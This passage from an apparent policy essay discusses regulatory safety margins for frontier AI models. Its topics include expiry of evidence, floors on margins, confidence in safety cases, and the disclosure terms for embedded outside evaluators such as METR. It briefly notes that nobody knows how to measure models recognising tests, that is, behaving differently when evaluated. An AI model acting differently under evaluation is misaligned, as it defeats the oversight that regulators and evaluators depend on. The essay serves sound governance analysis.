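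The regulator could give every reduction an expiry date, and end it early if the developer retrained the model or connected it to new tools. That protects the public but gives developers less reason to test. Suppose the $40 million gain comes from four months of sales and the study takes two of them, which cuts the gain to $20 million. With an even chance of success and a duty to report, the expected gain of $10 million is offset by an expected loss of $10 million. The developer would still have to pay for the study, so it would accept the heavy safeguards and move on to the next model.

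Developers could start testing a model before it is finished, and reuse the same methods and staff for each new model. The regulator could also accept evidence from an older model if the developer showed that the new one differed only in minor ways, but the jump from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 suggests it should do so cautiously.

A floor would protect against evidence that looked good but was wrong. If the total factor could never fall below 3, a developer with an elicitation factor of 1.8 could gain by lowering the other factor from 3.16 to about 1.7. Beyond that, better evidence would bring no further benefit, as with the floor on bank capital. That drawback seems acceptable where nobody knows how to measure test recognition, and the regulator could lower the floor if methods improved.

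### Can anyone judge the evidence?

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence a safety case deserves. They examined a small part of an argument that a model could not give serious help to cyberattackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 90 per cent confidence in each, their confidence in the conclusion would be only about 48 per cent.

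A full safety case has many more components. The calculation assumes that they are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them fails, so separate lines of evidence for the same claim could improve the result. But an official asked to approve a factor of 1.8 instead of 3.16 will often lack the evidence to distinguish between them. A small set of permitted values, such as 3, 2 and 1, would at least avoid false precision.

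Feakins and colleagues describe another danger, "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. They criticise much of the AI work on safety cases for arguing only that testers found no problem just before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. A margin that only final tests could reduce would encourage the same habit. A regulator could also give credit for evidence from training, such as records showing that a developer removed dangerous material from the data.

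### Developers that withhold results or leave

A regulator might require developers to register each study before it begins, listing the model version, the tasks and the planned effort. If a registered study never produced a report, officials would know to ask why. Registration is a weaker protection for AI than for medicines, because a drug company can't easily run a secret trial on hundreds of patients, but a developer can test its model overnight and register the study after seeing the result.

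A developer can also release the model somewhere else. A large market such as the European Union has some influence over foreign developers because they want to sell there, but it can't stop people elsewhere from using a model that doesn't meet its margin. AISI found that two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a margin delayed one company's model by a year, criminals might have a comparable model well before the year ended.

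A delay of a few months may still be worthwhile if software companies use it to fix weaknesses. The margin is also easier to defend when it requires safeguards than when it blocks release, because honest customers can use the model while the developer collects evidence. Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation and outside checks in aviation have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. But an AI developer can avoid one country's rules more easily than an aircraft maker can avoid those checks.

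### Outside evaluators

An evaluator inside the company could notice an unregistered test or a half-hearted elicitation study. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It argued that outsiders should see safety-relevant information and report their conclusions, because the company couldn't publish all of it without helping criminals or competitors.

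*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the publication terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

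Under terms OpenAI announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire share the work. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four evaluators are harder to influence than one, but an agreed scope may exclude awkward questions, and a delay of a few months could last longer than the model stays on the market.

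Even generous disclosure terms leave the public dependent on the evaluator's judgement. In its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know that important evidence is missing, but they can't judge for themselves which interpretation is right.

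SE Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, an essay that appeared in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit. The ban on vetoes addresses part of this criticism, but an evaluator that works in a company's offices by invitation still has to consider whether the company will invite it back.

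An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The companies can't choose to cancel these audits. But one model can replace another within months, so annual audits would be better suited to checking a developer's testing methods and records than the margin for a particular model.

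A reducible margin would put more pressure on evaluators than either arrangement, because a single number in their report could be worth $40 million to the developer. If developers could choose their evaluators, they would tend to pick those with a record of finding small gaps. The regulator could avoid this by assigning the evaluators and charging developers a fee that did not depend on the result.
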